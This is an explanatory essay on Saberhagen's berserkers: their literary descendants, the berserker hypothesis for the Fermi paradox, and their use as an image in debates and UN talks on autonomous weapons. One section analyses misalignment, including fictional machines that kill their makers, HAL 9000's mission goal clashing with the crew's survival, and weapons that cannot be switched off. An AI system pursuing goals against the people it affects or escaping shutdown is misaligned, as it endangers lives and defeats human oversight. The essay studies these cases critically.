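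Its bargaining also looks more like calculation than hatred. It asks several times for a life to destroy, but when Sabel offers it an animal, it refuses and holds out for a human being. A machine that hated all life would presumably have been glad to kill the animal. The berserker in "Without a Thought" is just as patient, playing checkers for hours with a man it means to kill.

The order to kill is enough to explain what the berserkers do, so "life-destroying" is a safer description than "life-hating". The berserker in "Goodlife" teaches a child to hate, but it could do that without hating anyone itself. This doesn't prove that the berserkers feel nothing. The Carmpan Historian wonders what thought can be if a mechanism seems to produce it, and he doesn't answer the question.

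## How have later writers used the berserkers as an image of automated weapons?

Later writers have used the berserkers mainly in science fiction and in scientific discussions of why we have found no sign of alien civilizations. At least one writer on artificial intelligence has used them too. As an image of automated weapons, they illustrate the danger of releasing a weapon that nobody can recall, but they are a poor guide to who would build such a weapon and how it would come to kill the wrong people.

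### Fiction

According to the SF Encyclopedia's entry on berserkers, the machines "soon became a significant icon of Genre SF", and the myth as a whole is perhaps more powerful than any single story Saberhagen wrote about it. The entry's long list of later examples supports this, since other writers have generally borrowed Saberhagen's machines but not his plots.

Works that Saberhagen authorized certainly borrowed the berserkers from him. *Starweb* (1976), an early science fiction wargame, licensed them as a role for players. The anthology *Berserker Base* (1985) contains berserker stories by Connie Willis, Larry Niven, Roger Zelazny, Poul Anderson, Stephen R. Donaldson and Edward Bryant, and Saberhagen wrote the material that links them.

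In Greg Bear's novel *The Forge of God* (1987), deceptive alien machines destroy Earth, while a rival group of machines rescues a few people and as many of the planet's records and living samples as it can. The attacking machines are built to wipe out any species that might one day threaten their makers, who may be long dead. The encyclopedia counts the novel among the berserkers' descendants but cites no acknowledgment by Bear, so the connection is a resemblance that critics have noticed. Unlike Saberhagen's machines, which are still fighting a war that ended long ago, Bear's are carrying out a policy that makes sense for as long as their makers survive.

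Other writers on the encyclopedia's list also kept the killing but gave it a different cause. In Alastair Reynolds's *Revelation Space* (2000) and its sequels, machines called Inhibitors follow a very long-term plan that may be benevolent. The "omegas" that ravage the galaxy in Jack McDevitt's *Cauldron* (2007) turn out to be berserkers only by accident. Adrian Tchaikovsky's Architects, in *Shards of Earth* (2021), reshape planets without caring about the inhabitants.

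David Brin, an astronomer and novelist, knew Saberhagen's work, since he mentions the berserkers by name in *Xenology*, an essay on the search for alien life. The SF Encyclopedia identifies at least one berserker-like faction among the machines in his story "Lungfish". In his novel *Existence* (2012), according to the encyclopedia's "Fermi Paradox" entry, rival alien emissaries hide in the solar system because they remember past berserker attacks. Brin's essay doesn't prove that either work grew out of Saberhagen's series, but it makes the connection much safer to draw than in Bear's case.

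### The berserker hypothesis

According to the berserker hypothesis, we detect no alien civilizations because self-copying killer probes have destroyed them. It has no single known author. It grew out of replies to Michael Hart and Frank Tipler, who had concluded that there are no such civilizations to detect.

Hart argued in 1975 that nothing in the laws of physics prevents travel between the stars, so anyone who had set out to settle the galaxy should have reached Earth long ago. Ships travelling close to the speed of light could fill the galaxy in 150,000 years, according to Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026), and Earth is 4.5 billion years old. Brin cites calculations by Eric Jones of Los Alamos in which even settlers who travel at no more than a tenth of the speed of light, and stop to build up each colony, still fill the galaxy within sixty million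 years.

Tipler strengthened the argument in 1980 by replacing the settlers with machines. A von Neumann probe, named after the mathematician John von Neumann, reaches a planetary system, builds copies of itself from local materials and sends them on to other stars. The senders have to build only the first few. If every probe makes two copies, the thirty-eighth generation has about 275 billion members, roughly as many as there are stars in the galaxy. Estimates of the time needed range from four million to 300 million years, according to *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011).

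Hart and Tipler took the absence of alien visitors as evidence that nobody is out there. Brin's principle of non-exclusiveness holds that alien species will not all behave alike. An explanation of the absence based on their habits, such as a preference for staying at home, therefore has to be true of every species, because a single civilization that sends out probes is enough to put one at every star.

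The berserker hypothesis rests on the same reasoning but has a different conclusion. A civilization able to fill the galaxy with exploratory probes could instead send probes built to kill. Brin worked out the consequences in his 1983 paper "The Great Silence". If this happened even once, the probes would from then on destroy each new civilization soon after it discovered radio. That would explain why we hear no signals and why nobody has settled on Earth, without assuming that life is rare or that star travel costs too much. It would also mean that our own broadcasts may already have revealed us to the probes.

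In *Xenology*, Brin describes two ways such machines could be released. He associates Saberhagen with the possibility that a civilization lets something so monstrous loose by accident. This doesn't quite match "Without a Thought", where the builders mean to release the machines in enemy territory. Brin credits the novelist Gregory Benford with a more calculated version, in which a paranoid species sends out probes that listen for new radio traffic and home in on it with bombs.

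The berserker hypothesis fits Earth's history much better with Benford's probes, which listen for radio, than with the Saberhagen machines it is named after. Saberhagen's berserkers attack all life, and Earth has had life for more than three billion years, so machines of that kind have either never come near Earth or not existed for long. Benford's probes would have had no reason to attack Earth until about a century ago.

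### Objections and replies

Even in Benford's version, defenders of the hypothesis have to explain why we are still alive. Anders Sandberg and Stuart Armstrong, then at the University of Oxford, argued in 2013 that berserkers able to destroy civilizations elsewhere would very probably have found and destroyed us by now, even if they multiplied slowly. Defenders can reply that the nearest probe is too far away to have heard us or to have arrived, but this weakens the hypothesis, which depends on probes being able to reach every star.

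Carl Sagan and William Newman doubted that advanced civilizations would build self-copying probes. They warned that unconstrained probes could infect the galaxy, according to *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026). *Fermi's Paradox* (2009), a review of the proposed solutions, also lists the danger to their creators as a possible reason not to build them. Brin's principle is a good reply, since every civilization would have to be cautious and Saberhagen's builders are the kind that would not be. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* offers an explanation for why we have not detected other civilizations that does not involve killer machines. A civilization must first survive long enough to run automated industry in space, and it may then expand without unconstrained copying, in a form that is hard for us to see.

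Axel Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, argues that no machine copies itself perfectly, and that with limited resources and lifespans even the best design eventually breaks down because errors cause more errors. Each civilization would have only a small sphere of probes around it, which would rule out galaxy-wide berserkers as well as peaceful explorers.

According to *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025), probes keep spreading as long as they copy themselves faster than they fail, and protecting their stored design would stop errors from accumulating. Protecting the design matters more, because probes with growing errors might multiply quickly at first and still die out later.

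In 2021 the economist Robin Hanson wrote that "Berserkers don't explain Great Silence", in a post reproduced in Fourmilab's *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes* (2021). He was quoting a study of probes that prey on other probes, which found that large numbers of the prey can survive. *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion about probes that, after a serious copying error, no longer recognize their relatives and consume them as raw material.

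These models test a narrower idea than the berserker hypothesis, because their predators hunt probes, not civilizations. They are still relevant, since berserkers that destroyed civilizations but missed their probes would leave some for us to find. But the predators in such models depend on their prey. In the standard Lotka–Volterra equations, with *x* prey and *y* predators, the number of prey changes at the rate *ax* − *bxy* and the number of predators at the rate *cxy* − *dy*. When prey become scarce, *cxy* shrinks, the predators decline and the prey recover. A berserker can build copies of itself from any suitable rock and would keep hunting until nothing was left, so Hanson's conclusion goes further than the models do.

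### Writing on AI and weapons

Mind Matters (2020), a site for news and analysis about natural and artificial intelligence, credits Saberhagen's Berserker series with helping to spread the idea of "pitiless machine warriors." Its article begins with the Norse warriors, whose ferocity terrified friend and foe alike, and remarks that machine warriors would be much more convenient for the same purposes. Pitilessness is part of what makes such machines attractive to the people who would use them.

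Two official papers on autonomous weapons do not mention Saberhagen or his machines. One is the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a set of draft rules from a UN group of government experts. The other is the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), in which the International Committee of the Red Cross comments on a later draft.

Brin, Mind Matters and the SF Encyclopedia concentrate on the machines when they describe the berserkers. None of them mentions goodlife or "In the Temple of Mars", which features a human cult.

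### Are the berserkers misaligned?

A machine is misaligned if it has a goal that its makers did not want or that those it affects could not accept. Berserkers are clearly misaligned in the second sense. Whether they are also misaligned in the first depends on what their builders wanted.

A badly chosen goal can make a machine dangerous even when it works perfectly. Unmanned Systems Technology (2016), a trade magazine, gives the example of HAL 9000, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, whose mission goal was incompatible with the crew's survival. A machine can also keep acting on a goal that no longer serves its purpose, as when a landmine kills a farmer years after the war. A machine that disobeys its orders has a different fault. HSToday makes a related distinction in military AI between a system crash and the actions of a misaligned system, because the two call for different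 precautions.

In the 1963 version, the berserkers are obedient. Their order no longer served a purpose once both empires were gone, and it was also badly chosen, since the builders presumably wanted victory but gave a much broader order. If so, the machines are misaligned on both grounds even though they follow their orders exactly, and making them more obedient would make things worse. The berserker that tricks Sabel is not rebelling either, since its orders never came from him.

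*Berserker Base* complicates this, because there the machines kill their builders too. The killing departs from their orders only if a malfunction caused it, and even then the machines don't decide to rebel.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Better engineering might prevent a malfunction but would not improve a bad order. A weapon that may keep following an order after the reason for it has passed needs an expiry date or a reliable way for someone to switch it off.

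### How well does the image fit real weapons?

The best argument for the image is that a berserker can become a catastrophe without hatred, rebellion or mechanical fault. Its makers only have to give it a broad order, let it choose its own targets, enable it to repair itself and leave out any dependable way of stopping it. Once they are dead, nobody has the authority to end the war. Its random tactics are also instructive, because they make it as unpredictable to its owners as to its enemies.

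The December 2025 GGE on LAWS draft text addresses some of the same dangers. It would prohibit the use of autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. It would also have states restrict how long and over what area an autonomous weapon operates, and ensure that someone can deactivate it in time or that it destroys or disables itself. A berserker fails all these tests. The draft also says that a weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without human intervention. A berserker largely meets this requirement because its goal never changes, but a fixed goal doesn't protect people if the goal is bad.

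In August 2026 the UN secretary-general and the president of the Red Cross urged governments to set limits on automated weapons "before these weapons proliferated beyond control". The concern in the Red Cross paper that quotes their appeal is that armies, criminals and terrorists will acquire the weapons, whereas berserkers spread by building more of themselves.

The image misleads when it makes people look for danger in a machine's feelings. The word "berserker" and the label "life-hating" both suggest rage, but the harm that worries the ICRC requires neither malice nor great intelligence. It includes attacks on people who should be spared, a mistake a berserker cannot make because it is supposed to kill everyone. In one of the ICRC's examples, a civilian bus becomes a military target while it carries troops, but is back in civilian use by the time the weapon strikes. The ICRC also sees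 a serious risk that autonomous weapons would attack wounded or surrendering soldiers.

An alien origin also makes the question of blame too easy. The berserkers' builders are dead, but real weapons have manufacturers, commanders and governments, and under the draft rules states and individuals remain responsible and cannot transfer that responsibility to machines. The image also omits the argument in favor of such weapons. In a session transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia's delegate said that they have big advantages and could significantly reduce harm. That claim may be wrong, but a comparison with machines built to exterminate life doesn't help us judge it. The berserkers are much more useful for thinking about how a weapon stops than about how it tells one target from another.

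Official definitions depend on whether a machine can choose and attack targets by itself, regardless of its origin or whether it feels hatred. The December 2025 draft by the group of experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member countries, covers weapons that "can identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator", even if a person has set the target parameters. In September 2026 the group's chair explained, in a session transcribed by the United Nations, that a system's capabilities matter, whatever its designers intended. The definition in the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 (2023) also depends on the role of the operator, and Aurel Sari's *Target Selection by AWS* (2026) points out that "operator" means a human being. A berserker would easily meet these definitions, but so would a small drone that finds its own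 targets. The group adopted its final report by consensus that September. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the report affirms the need for human control and judgment, but Russia, the United States and others weakened it, and it no longer refers to predictability or reliability. By then 76 countries supported negotiating binding rules, but the review conference in November did not give them a mandate to do so. Ana-Maria Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations all week and the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Under the final decision, which negotiators announced on November 21, countries will "elaborate" an instrument that may or may not be binding, and the experts will report back in 2028.
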